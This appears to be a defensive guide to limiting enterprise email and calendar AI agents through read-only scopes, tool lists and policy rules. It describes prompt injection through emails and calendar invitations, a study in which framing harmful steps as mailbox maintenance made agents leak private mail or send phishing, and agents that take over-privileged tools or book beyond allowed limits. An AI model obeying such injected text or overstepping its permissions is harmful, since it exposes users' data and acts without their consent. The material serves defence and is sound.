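# Read-only access and policy restrictions for enterprise AI agents that handle email and calendars

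## How an email and calendar agent works and how a message can misdirect it

An email and calendar agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a person's mailbox and calendar by calling software tools. It searches messages, summarises threads, drafts replies and looks for free slots, and some agents also send mail and book meetings. Companies buy these agents from Microsoft, Google and many smaller vendors, or assemble them from open-source parts, and connect them to staff accounts.

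The agent usually works with the employee's permissions. Google, for example, states that the connections it offers to outside agents inherit the user's permissions. Unless someone narrows that access, the agent can open whatever the employee can, and any message it sends goes out under the employee's name. Administrators therefore make the access read-only, block invitations and other outgoing mail, limit which messages the agent may read, or require a person to approve particular actions before they go ahead. These settings act at different points between the employee's question and the mailbox, and how well they work depends largely on where they act.

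### One request, step by step

When an employee types "What is on my calendar tomorrow?", the application sends the question to the model with a list of tools. A tool is an operation that the agent can call, such as "list events" or "create event", with arguments such as a start and an end date. The model has no direct connection to the calendar and only produces text. When a question needs calendar data, the model outputs a tool call, which in this case contains the tool's name and tomorrow's date. Ordinary software then carries out the call. In a similar example from Google's setup instructions, the application answers "When is my next meeting with Ariel?" by calling a tool named list_events and describing the meeting that it finds.

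In many products the call goes to an MCP server, which offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Google's *MCP Reference* describes such a server as a proxy that sits between the AI application and the outside service and translates the service's responses into a format the application can use. The application can also request the server's list of tools, which it then passes to the model. Other agents call the mail provider's programming interface directly, but the steps are otherwise the same.

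The calendar service accepts a call only if it carries a valid token, the credential that gives the agent access to a mailbox or calendar. Usually the employee has signed in earlier and agreed to a list of scopes, which are named permissions attached to the token, such as permission to read events (Microsoft calls them permissions). Google's access tokens last about an hour, but an application that holds a refresh token can obtain new ones without another sign-in, so access can continue long after the conversation for which the employee granted it.

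The service checks the token and returns tomorrow's events, with their titles, times, attendees and descriptions. The application adds this text to the model's input, next to the question, and the model either writes the answer or makes another call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) treats this loop of tool calls as the defining feature of an agent.

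### How a message becomes an instruction

When the model answers, its input is text that includes both the employee's question and whatever other people wrote in the event descriptions. Prompt injection is text in a message, event or page that the model treats as an instruction even though it didn't come from the user. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or token, because the agent makes the call with a valid credential. To the mail service, that call looks like any other.

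Christodorescu and colleagues explain that agents would not work if they ignored every instruction that did not come from the user. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool, and that documentation consists of instructions. An agent summarising one software issue may also discover that it depends on another and sensibly decide to cover both. Such adjustments differ from an attack in who wrote the text and how far it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably tell who wrote it. Email makes this harder because ordinary messages are full of requests. "Please send me the slides before Thursday" is an instruction from a third party, and the employee may want the agent to act on it.

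Anyone who knows a user's address can put text before the agent by sending an email or a calendar invitation, and many calendars add invitations before the user has accepted them. As of October 2026, Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings: the calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded to the invitation email. Known senders are the user's contacts, members of the same organisation and people the user has interacted with before. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, reports that by default Google adds only events from people the user has already interacted with. An administrator can choose a different default, but according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* each user can override it. An invitation that stays off the calendar still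 arrives as an email, so these settings do little to protect an agent that also reads the mailbox.

Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, is less selective. By default, it adds new meeting requests to a user's calendar as tentative, and administrators cannot change this setting for user mailboxes, according to Microsoft's *Set-CalendarProcessing*. Users can turn off automatic processing in Outlook, but they must then handle every reply to an invitation by hand, according to UWM's university help page *M365 Outlook (How To) Prevent Tentative Meeting Invites Appearing on Calendar*.

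Deleting a hostile invitation from the inbox may not stop the agent from reading it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft cracks down on malicious meeting invites* reports that the calendar entry used to remain after a security team deleted the email. Microsoft has since changed the "Hard Delete" action in Defender for Office 365, its mail security product, to delete the linked entry too. The action still doesn't remove events from calendar files (.ics), and an entry can return if the sender resends the invitation.

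*The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) describes how researchers at Miggo Security used a calendar invitation to influence the answers of Gemini, Google's assistant. Google has since fixed the flaw.

### What can go wrong, and through whose fault

The possible harm falls into three kinds, and each needs different access:

- Disclosure: information reaches someone who should not have it. The agent must be able to read the information, and there must be an outbound route, which is any way data can leave the organisation: an email, an invitation, a shared event, a web request, a loaded image.
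- Unwanted action: the agent sends a message, invites people or accepts a meeting that the employee did not want. This takes a tool that acts and a token that permits the action.
- Loss of data: the agent deletes or overwrites messages or events. This takes permission to delete or change.

Read-only access means that an agent's token or tools let it read but not send, change or delete anything. This directly addresses unwanted actions and loss of data. It does less to prevent disclosure because the agent can still read the data, which is half of the problem.

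An attacker can cause any of these, but so can an ordinary mistake. If an employee asks the agent to cancel "the Thursday meeting", the request is vague enough that the model has to guess, and it might delete the whole weekly series. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users often leave their tasks underspecified, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs because the model picks its words partly at random. Twenty correct cancellations are therefore decent evidence, but not a guarantee, that the next one will be correct.

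Which controls help depends on whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. A spam filter or a rule about unknown senders may stop an attacker's message, but it won't stop the agent from misreading an employee's request. A token without delete permission prevents the deletion in both cases. The frequency of failures also differs, because an attacker can repeatedly try new wording to make the model fail, whereas mistakes occur at the model's usual error rate.

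### Four places for a restriction

The simplest way for an administrator to stop the agent from sending invitations is to add "never invite anyone" to the instructions that the application gives the model. The model will usually comply, but the instruction sits in the same input as the messages, and its effect depends on how the model weighs it against everything else there. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a rule trained into a model holds only with some probability, which changes with the input. The same applies to written instructions. A check that is right 99% of the time still fails in 1% of cases, which an attacker can exploit.

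The administrator can instead take "create event" off the tool list. The model may still write a call to that tool, but the software that carries out calls has nothing to run. How precisely an administrator can restrict the agent this way depends on how the vendor has divided up the tools. Google's server for Gmail has separate tools for searching threads and for creating drafts. Microsoft's Work IQ server has ten general tools, and the agent creates a calendar event by calling a general "create" tool with an argument that specifies the calendar, so removing that tool blocks more than invitations. A tool list also restricts only the agent that uses it. If that agent can also run code, and the code can get at the token, removing the tool may do little to stop the agent from creating events.

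A restriction on the token avoids this weakness because the calendar service itself refuses to create an event if the token lacks the scope for it, whichever tool or program made the call. Microsoft's administration centre offers a related control one step earlier. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator must grant a permission for each MCP server, and no user or agent can use a server that the administrator has blocked. Scopes are coarse, however. A scope that allows an agent to create events normally allows it to invite a stranger's address as well as a colleague's.

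Drawing that distinction requires a policy rule, which is a condition that software outside the model checks to decide whether to allow, block or hold an action. For example, a rule can check the arguments of a call and hold any event with an attendee from another company until the employee approves it. The rule works only if the software checks every call against it. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcing rules on tool calls can leave gaps, because agents lack the clean layers at which an operating system checks its programs. A check that relies on a second language model's judgment is not a policy rule in this sense, because that judgment is uncertain too.

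The tool list, the token and the policy rule all take effect after the model has written its call. Software compares the call with something fixed, regardless of what led the model to write it. An instruction takes effect earlier, through the model, so text that misdirects the model can also defeat the instruction. Instructions still help because they make mistakes rarer and spare the employee many refused calls, but an important rule should not exist only as an instruction.

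### How often attacks on mailbox agents succeed

Security researchers measured this in 2026, using their own mailboxes filled with invented data. They built agents from four open-source frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex, aiwaves-cn/agents and Griptape) and ran them with six models. Three came from American companies (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three from Chinese companies (Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2). In each trial, a hostile email was meant to make the agent do one of four things: pass private mail to the attacker, send a phishing link to a contact, give its user a false answer, or delete messages or clutter the drafts folder.

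Simple injections, which openly tell the model to do something else, succeeded in only 5% to 8% of trials. The researchers' own technique presented the harmful step as mailbox maintenance required before the user's task could continue, and it succeeded in 353 of 480 trials, or 74%. Its success rate was lowest against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 58%, and highest against DeepSeek V3.2, at 85%. Attempts to leak private mail succeeded in 77% of trials, and attempts to send a phishing message succeeded in 68%.

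The researchers then tested 63 existing email agents from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish software and models. They ran every agent with each of the six models on Gmail, and with GPT-5.2 on up to ten mail services. In all 870 test cases, the agent eventually sent a planted confidential message to an account that the researchers controlled. The researchers kept trying until an attack worked, which took 1,627 attempts in total, so a single email succeeded a little more than half the time. That failure rate offers defenders little protection, because an attacker can easily send another email. Of the 67 vendors and framework makers that the researchers warned, 22 had acknowledged the problem by publication, and the flaws with official vulnerability numbers were still open.

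The 63 agents all have public code repositories, so the test does not cover the assistants that Microsoft and Google build into their office products. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer ones since. The rates for current models may well be lower. But the gap between 8% and 74% came from changing the attack on the same models, which is a reason not to rely much on a model's good score against familiar attacks.

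The researchers repeated the 480 trials with defences in place. General-purpose defences in the prompt, such as warnings to the model or markers around the email text, had almost no effect and left the attack's success rate between 71% and 73%. An instruction written for this particular attack lowered the rate to 61%. Language models that screened the incoming text for attacks left it at about 70%. Progent, which checks each tool call against the privileges that the task requires, cut it to 27%. The researchers' own safeguard, which looks up the true state of the mailbox with the provider and checks whether the tool and recipient fit the task, stopped every attack. However, they had designed it against this specific attack, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop others.

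Progent blocks the calls that its policies forbid, but in the remaining 27%, the researchers explain, the harmful call could be one that the policy allowed. Enforcement outside the model therefore depends on which calls the policy permits. Of the 127 attacks that failed without any added defence, 7 did so because the agent lacked the tool or permission they required.

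## Deciding which permissions the agent needs

The administrator should start from the agent's tasks, not from the vendor's list of features. For each task, the administrator writes down what the agent must read, change and send. The administrator then removes every permission that no task uses.

Removing a permission is worthwhile even if the agent seems to have no reason to use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents frequently pick a tool with more privileges than the job requires. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues that companies usually give an agent every credential its role might ever need, and that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, whatever its reasoning.

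Consider, as an illustration, an invented firm with 400 staff and about 40,000 messages in each mailbox. It wants an agent to do two things:

- Write a morning briefing for each employee. The agent reads the messages that have arrived since the previous working day, the threads they belong to and the day's events. It changes nothing and sends nothing.
- Propose meeting times on request. The agent reads when the employee and the other participants are free. The employee picks a time and sends the invitation.

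The agent doesn't need permission to send email, even if the employee receives the briefing that way. Ordinary software can take the finished text and send it to the employee's own address or show it in a chat window, so the model never chooses a recipient.

### Five levels of access

Most of what an email and calendar agent might need falls into five levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What this adds to the risk |
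|---|---|---|
| Free/busy | See when people are occupied, without titles, attendees or descriptions | Reveals working patterns but little else |
| Read | Open messages and events | Private data and outsiders' text both reach the model |
| Draft | Save unsent messages in the mailbox | The employee may send a bad draft without checking it |
| Schedule | Create, move and cancel events | Invitations can leave the firm, and other people's plans change |
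| Send | Email any address under the employee's name | Data can leave in one step, usually for good |

The biggest increase in risk comes from moving from free/busy access to read access. Free/busy data consists only of times, so an attacker cannot use it to send text to the model. An agent that can open messages and events can see whatever outsiders have written there, along with the firm's own correspondence.

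An agent that can send calendar invitations can send free text to any address, much as it could by email. Scheduling access can also cause trouble without an attacker. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had reserved gym classes for its user further ahead than the booking system permitted and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, treats the case as an example of unintended behaviour. The user had not explicitly approved the change, and the agent could not reverse it. An office agent might similarly cancel a colleague's meeting because it occupies the best slot.

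A higher permission level does not always include the lower ones. For example, an agent could have permission to schedule without permission to read mail, which is a useful combination.

### Which combinations are dangerous

Two rules of thumb help to judge a set of permissions as a whole. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data:

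- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could serve to steal the data.

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent private data, untrusted content and external communication together. An agent that reads email necessarily has the first two, so the administrator has to restrict external communication. In *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, Willison writes that this is generally the easiest of the three to remove. The 63 public email agents that all leaked a planted message in the 2026 tests had all three.

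Willison counts every outbound route as external communication, even a link the user clicks, so an agent without permission to send may still have all three capabilities.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
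- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties within one session, Meta requires the agent to have supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes changing state as well as communicating externally. An agent that can read and delete mail but cannot communicate externally therefore has all three of Meta's properties but only two of Willison's capabilities.

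Meta tests the rule on an invented email assistant. A spam message tells it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker, and Meta describes three ways to prevent this:

- Remove A by letting the agent process mail only from trustworthy senders. For the 400-person firm, this would leave new clients out of the briefing, and an attacker who took over a trusted sender's account could still reach the agent.
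- Remove B by giving the agent no sensitive data, for instance by running it in a test environment. A briefing on an empty mailbox is of no use to anyone.
- Restrict C so that the agent can send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The firm loses little here, since neither of its tasks involves sending.

Saving a draft changes the mailbox, so on a literal reading, an agent that only writes drafts still has property C. Meta's example suggests a more lenient reading, in which the agent may write the draft as long as a person checks it before it is sent.

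Both rules have gaps. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* objects that the trifecta covers only data theft, and not an agent that an attacker misdirects into changing records or deleting files. This describes the trifecta's scope fairly, so an administrator who uses only the trifecta could approve an agent that can empty a mailbox.

Meta's rule covers that case but has a different weakness. In *New prompt injection papers*, and on Hacker News as simonw (2025), Willison (2025) objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", although it can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that takes public booking requests for a meeting room sees nothing confidential, but a hostile request could make it fill the room's calendar with false bookings. Willison adds that an exception for this combination would spoil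 the rule's simplicity.

Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of granting no more access than a task requires. Following Meta's rule does not protect against the agent's mistakes, false statements in its answers, or a user who approves everything without reading. Neither rule depends on how much data the agent can read, so an agent that can read one message and an agent that can read 16 million both count as having access to private data.

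The rules therefore work best as a quick way to reject a design. If an agent has all three properties and nobody supervises it, the administrator should change the design. If it has only two, the administrator should still check the permission list line by line.

### The example firm's permission table

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends judging a least-privilege mechanism by the attacks it prevents, the legitimate actions it blocks, and the burden it puts on users. The firm's table therefore records how each refusal limits legitimate work and burdens users.

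| Permission | Task that uses it | Decision | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free/busy times of the employee and colleagues | Meeting times | Grant | The agent could only guess at free slots |
| Read the employee's own events | Briefing | Grant | The briefing could show that 10:00 is taken, but not by what |
| Read the employee's own messages | Briefing | Grant | The briefing would cover the calendar only |
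| Read colleagues' messages and event details | None | Refuse | The agent cannot judge which of a colleague's meetings could move |
| Draft | None | Refuse | The employee copies any suggested reply from the briefing |
| Schedule | None | Refuse | The employee sends each invitation by hand |
| Send | None | Refuse | Routine replies wait until the employee sends them |
| Change or delete messages | None | Refuse | The employee files and deletes mail as before |

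A firm can roughly estimate how much time employees would spend on scheduling if the agent weren't allowed to do it. Suppose each of 400 employees arranges four meetings a week and needs a minute to send each invitation. That takes four minutes per person, or about 27 hours a week across the firm. If the agent sent those 1,600 invitations and got 1% of them wrong, it would send 16 wrong invitations a week, some of them to clients. Many firms would accept four minutes of work per person to avoid that. A recruitment agency that books interviews all day might let the agent send invitations, but it would then need to require approval or set other conditions.

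Denying the agent access to colleagues' mail and event details gives up very little and greatly limits the harm it can do. An agent that acts with one employee's access can reach that employee's 40,000 messages, plus anything colleagues have shared. If the firm instead gave the agent a single credential for all mailboxes, which is often quicker to set up, one misdirected run could reach 16 million messages.

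The table also shows that the briefing requires reading mail, whereas proposing times requires only free/busy data and the employee's request. The firm could therefore run a separate agent for each task. If the scheduling agent never sees outsiders' text, it lacks property A, and the firm could later let it send invitations without breaking Meta's rule. However, the employee would have to type in the participants, because the scheduling agent could not look up "the meeting Anna asked for" in the mailbox.

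This works only if the agents stay separate. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions can combine across a company's agents. If the briefing agent passes Anna's email to the scheduling agent, any hostile text in the email goes with it. The pair then has all three properties, although neither agent has all three alone. The administrator should apply both rules to every group of agents that exchange text.

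Even a careful table leaves the agent with more access than its tasks need. Most services issue tokens and scopes through the OAuth standard. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as reading messages, rather than the particular messages a task concerns. If an employee receives 60 new messages a day, the briefing needs only those and their threads, but the read permission gives the agent access to all 40,000 messages. Narrowing the access further requires limits on which messages the agent may read.

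### Deriving the permissions automatically

An administrator can choose scopes for two tasks by hand, but large services have many overlapping scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the smallest set of scopes sufficient for an agent's tasks. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy of 17 scopes, so choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately does not always give the smallest set overall.

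MiniScope first reads the service's public documentation to find out which operations each scope allows. If everything that one scope allows is also available under another, it places the smaller scope below the larger one. The agent then submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to carry out. For each scope *v*, the solver sets *x*<sub>*v*</sub> to 1 if the agent should have the scope and to 0 if not. It minimises

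Σ cost(*v*) · *x*<sub>*v*</sub>

on the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each planned operation. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

Suppose the agent must check free/busy times and read events. In this invented example, a free/busy scope allows one operation, an event-reading scope allows four, and a full-calendar scope allows twelve, including everything in the other two. The solver selects the two smaller scopes because their operation counts add up to five, which is less than twelve.

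MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope that the agent doesn't already have, and the user can approve it once, for the session, or permanently. It keeps the real credential away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

The researchers tested the system on ten applications, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook and Outlook Calendar. Language models generated the requests, which ranged from a single operation to workflows across three applications. The researchers also asked five models to choose the scopes directly. The three proprietary models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the best set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in only 20% to 34%. The proprietary models' errors were mostly requests for too much access. Newer models may do better. The comparison also favours MiniScope somewhat, because the "best" set is the one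 its own solver chose.

The researchers also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's connectors requested with what their advertised tools needed. The Gmail connector's permissions allowed 50 operations when its tools needed only 32, and the Google Calendar connector's allowed 12 when its tools needed only 5. Both connectors could have changed or deleted data, although ChatGPT presented them as read-only. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested no extra permissions. These figures date from December 2025, and OpenAI may have changed its connectors since. But a product's description doesn't establish that its access is read-only, so the firm should compare the scopes on the consent screen with its own table.

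MiniScope does not stop an attack that stays within a granted scope, such as one that makes the briefing agent read old contracts instead of this morning's mail. If a hostile message adds a deletion to the agent's plan, the solver works out the permission for the deletion too, and the user has to notice and refuse it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The test shows how often confirmation prompts would appear, but not how carefully real people would read them.

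Counting operations is also a crude measure of harm. In Zhu and colleagues' hierarchy for Google Calendar, the scope for reading events in general ranks below the scope for reading only public events, because it allows fewer operations. An administrator worried about disclosure would probably reverse the order. The researchers do allow for other measures. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that they do not discuss whether the best set of permissions is unique. Two sets can both be sufficient without either being narrower than the other, and someone then has to decide which access matters more.

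### What government agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries, including CISA and the NSA in the United States, published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). Two examples of excessive permissions in the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), could apply to the 400-person firm: a calendar bot that can see all meeting data instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

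The agencies recommend using a trusted registry for the inventory, with each agent's identity tied to an authorised role. Organisations should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to any unlisted agent or cryptographic key. They should also keep a registry of third-party components and restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions. The example firm could store its permission table in the agent's registry entry so that reviewers can see why the agent holds each permission.

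The agencies recommend giving an agent only the privileges each task requires, limited to the exact resources, operations and timeframes. They prefer credentials that expire when the job is complete, and they want systems to check authorisation at each request, not only at start-up. In one of their scenarios, the owner of a purchasing agent reviewed its broad permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The firm should therefore review its task list again whenever it adds a tool or a task.

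The agencies also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Proposing times from free/busy data qualifies. The morning briefing is a poor fit because almost every mailbox contains something sensitive, so a firm that took the advice literally would not build it. On a less strict reading, the firm could start where a leak would do the least damage and leave out the mailboxes of the personnel and legal departments. The agencies recommend expanding access in stages. Starting with 20 volunteers would expose 800,000 messages instead of 16 million, and the firm could find out whether the briefing is useful enough to justify wider access.

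## Granting read-only access in Google Workspace and Microsoft 365

The example firm decided that its briefing agent may read each employee's mail and events, and that its scheduling agent may see only free/busy times. The administrator must now find scopes that match those decisions. Some scope names are misleading, and Gmail's commonly used scope for writing drafts also lets the agent send mail.

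### Google's scopes for Gmail and Calendar

An email and calendar agent is most likely to request the scopes below. The Gmail rows follow the descriptions that Google publishes for developers.

| Scope | Allows | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Viewing labels and headers | Message bodies |
| gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings | Any change, any sending |
| gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending email | Reading or deleting received mail |
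| gmail.send | Sending email | Reading anything |
| gmail.modify | Reading, drafting, sending, labelling, moving mail to the trash | Permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| gmail.settings.basic | Changing settings and filters | Reading or sending messages |
| calendar.events.freebusy | Seeing when people are occupied | Titles, attendees, descriptions |
| calendar.events.readonly | Viewing events on all the user's calendars | Any change |
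| calendar.events | Viewing, creating, changing and deleting events | Changing who may see the calendar |

The briefing needs gmail.readonly because it summarises message bodies, which the narrower gmail.metadata scope hides. The narrower scope could suit an agent that only counts unanswered messages, but the model would still see some text written by outsiders, because the scope includes headers and the sender writes the subject line.

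Google also classifies its scopes by how strictly it reviews the applications that request them. It puts gmail.readonly in the strictest class ("restricted") and gmail.send one class lower ("sensitive"). The classes reflect how much user data an application can obtain, so they are a poor guide to what an agent could do by acting. An agent with only gmail.send cannot read any messages, but it can email every client under an employee's name. The gmail.send scope does suit the ordinary software that delivers the firm's briefing, as long as that software has its own token and the model cannot use that token.

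The calendar.events.readonly scope covers every calendar the employee can open, including those that colleagues have shared in full, so it would let the agent read colleagues' event details, which the firm had refused to allow. Google has a narrower scope, calendar.events.owned.readonly, for calendars the user owns, but Google's setup guide for its MCP servers does not list it among the scopes to request. The firm would have to test whether the Calendar server accepts it. If the server does not, colleagues could share only their free/busy times with each other.

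### Why a draft-only Gmail agent can still send

Many companies want an agent that drafts replies but leaves sending them to the employee. No Gmail scope allows drafting without also allowing sending. Google's *Method: users.drafts.send*, last updated in April 2026, lists full mailbox access, gmail.modify and gmail.compose, any one of which is enough to send an existing draft. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the same three scopes for the tool that creates a draft, so any token that can create a draft through Google's server can also send one.

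A "draft-only" Gmail agent is prevented from sending mail only by its tool list, so the protection ends once somebody adds a sending tool or the agent can run code that has access to the token.

The example firm avoids this by not letting the agent save drafts, so employees copy suggested replies from the briefing. A firm that finds the copying too tedious could have a small program save the drafts. The program would hold the gmail.compose token, and its only function would be to save text from the model as a draft. The token would still permit sending, but the model couldn't make the program send email.

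### Microsoft's permissions for Outlook

Applications reach Microsoft 365 mailboxes and calendars through Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface. Its permissions divide the work differently.

| Permission | Allows | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadBasic | Reading senders, recipients, subjects and dates | Bodies, previews, attachments |
| Mail.Read | Reading messages in full | Any change, any sending |
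| Mail.ReadWrite | Reading, creating, changing and deleting messages, drafts included | Sending |
| Mail.Send | Sending email as the user | Reading anything |
| MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Changing settings and inbox rules | Reading or sending messages |
| Calendars.ReadBasic | Reading times, titles and attendees | Descriptions, attachments |
| Calendars.Read | Reading events in full | Any change |
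| Calendars.ReadWrite | Reading, creating, changing and deleting events | Changing mailbox settings |

Microsoft separates drafting from sending, so an Outlook agent with Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send can write drafts but cannot send them. However, Mail.ReadWrite also lets the agent delete the employee's mail. Gmail's compose scope, by contrast, lets an agent send email but not access received messages. The better choice depends on whether a company is more worried about an agent leaking information or deleting mail.

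Conversion tables between the two systems can hide this difference. Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, pairs gmail.modify with Mail.ReadWrite for modifying and labelling mail. The pairing is right for that task, but an administrator who uses it to copy a Microsoft set-up to Google would give the agent the ability to send mail, which it didn't have in Outlook.

Free/busy access is also harder to arrange in Microsoft 365. Graph has no permission that covers only free/busy times, and the narrowest calendar permission, Calendars.ReadBasic, includes titles. An outsider who sends an invitation chooses its title, so the scheduling agent would be exposed to outsiders' text. The firm can put a tool between the agent and Graph that returns only the times. The model then receives no titles, although the token would still allow access to them.

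Calendar write permission deserves particular caution on both systems, because either one can email an event to its attendees even if the token has no permission to send mail.

### One mailbox or all of them

An administrator cannot tell from a permission's name how many mailboxes it opens. In Microsoft 365, Mail.Read can be granted as delegated or application access. With delegated access, the application acts for a signed-in employee and can reach only what that employee can reach. With application access, it acts without a signed-in user, and Mail.Read covers every mailbox in the organisation. At the example firm, delegated access for one employee covers 40,000 messages, while application access covers 16 million.

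Google's counterpart to application access is a service account with domain-wide delegation. An administrator approves a list of scopes for the account, which can then act as any user in the company within those scopes.

Developers understandably ask for domain-wide delegation so that the agent can prepare the morning briefing before employees sign in, but delegated access also allows this if the application holds a refresh token. Google issues that token only if the access request includes the setting access_type=offline. An administrator who hears that the agent "keeps logging people out" should check this setting before agreeing to domain-wide delegation.

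Sometimes a firm needs application access, for instance for an agent that handles several shared mailboxes. Exchange can narrow that access with role-based access control for applications. The administrator defines a group of mailboxes, such as those of the firm's 20 volunteers, registers the application in Exchange, and assigns it a role, such as reading mail, for that group only.

Exchange adds its own grants to those in Entra ID, the Microsoft identity service where administrators normally approve application permissions. If the application already has organisation-wide Mail.Read in Entra ID, the Exchange role for 20 mailboxes does not restrict its access, and the agent can still read all 400. The administrator has to remove the Entra grant, then try to open a mailbox outside the group to confirm that Exchange refuses. Even then, the agent can read all the mail in each of the 20 mailboxes.

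### Who may approve the access

Restricting one agent to read-only access does little good if employees can easily connect another. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 both let administrators control consent, the step where someone agrees to the scopes an application requests. In Microsoft's Entra ID, an administrator can stop employees from approving applications and send their requests to a reviewer. Application permissions always need an administrator's approval. In Google Workspace, the corresponding settings are under Security > API controls in the admin console. According to Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026), administrators can also manage and revoke outside agents' access there.

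Google's own agents have a separate setting, which allows access by default. Employees can use the agents in Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for company agents, and the agents can request any Workspace data (*Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*). An administrator can turn this off for all agents and then allow particular ones, because an individual agent's settings override the general setting. Another setting controls whether Gemini Enterprise can reach Workspace data at all. If it is off, no agent gets the data, even if the agent is otherwise allowed. Companies with an Enterprise Standard or Plus subscription can find links to many such settings in the AI control center, which Google introduced in *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026).

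An application can request broader scopes than the company configured. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of n8n, a workflow automation tool, had limited the Google Cloud project to read-only scopes but still could not sign in without granting full permission. Another participant explained that n8n's ready-made Gmail connection adds gmail.modify and gmail.compose to the request, and that the sign-in fails if the user declines them. The suggested fix was a custom connection that requests only the read-only scope. This is one forum thread, and n8n may have changed the connection since, but it is common for the vendor to choose the scopes of a ready-made connection, leaving the customer to accept them or not use the connection.

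### Switches that turn off write actions

Employees often reach their mailboxes through a connector, a ready-made link between an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude and an outside service. OpenAI and Anthropic let administrators of company accounts turn off individual actions in a connector, so that staff can search mail but not send it. In Microsoft's Copilot, administrators use the control described earlier to grant or block a whole MCP server at a time.

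Turning off an action in a connector changes the list of tools but usually doesn't change the token's permissions. For example, the Gmail connector in Veryfront, a platform for building agents, uses a token with the gmail.modify scope, which covers reading, drafting, sending, labelling and moving mail to the trash. The connector marks its listing, fetching and searching tools as read-only and all others as writing. If a company allows only the read-only tools, the agent's token still permits sending mail.

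How much this matters depends on who holds the token. If the token stays on the vendor's server and the model can only call the listed tools, a hostile email cannot make the agent send anything. The extra permission becomes dangerous if an attacker breaks into the vendor's systems or a later update changes the switch. Zhu and colleagues found the same mismatch in ChatGPT's connectors in December 2025.

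MCP servers can attach hints to their tools that indicate whether each one is read-only. Google's server, for example, marks its draft tool as not read-only. These hints can be wrong, so a switch that relies on them works only if the server's developer has labelled every tool correctly.

When the switch, the tool list and the token disagree, the narrowest of them decides, but only for calls that pass through it. Four cases cover most of what an administrator will meet:

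| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Write switch off, token can write | The assistant refuses to write. Other software with the same token can still do it |
| Write switch on, token read-only | The model makes the call, and Google or Microsoft rejects it |
| Tool on the list, scope missing | The same rejection, which the employee may see as an error |
| No such tool, scope present | The agent cannot act through its tools. Code with the token can |

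Google's setup guide produces both of the last two cases. It describes servers that can schedule meetings, but the three Calendar scopes it tells developers to add are all for reading, so an attempt to create an event should fail. For Gmail, it recommends gmail.readonly together with gmail.compose, which also lets the agent send mail. For a read-only agent, the administrator has to leave out gmail.compose and confirm that the assistant doesn't request it anyway.

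Tool lists can also grow without anyone at the company changing them. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) says that agents that look up their tools at runtime benefit automatically from improvements to the servers. If Google later adds a tool for sending email, an agent that holds gmail.compose could then send email. An agent with only gmail.readonly could see the new tool but would get an error if it tried to use it. This is the best practical argument for restricting the token even where the tool list looks restrictive enough today.

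### Google's rules for agents from November 2026

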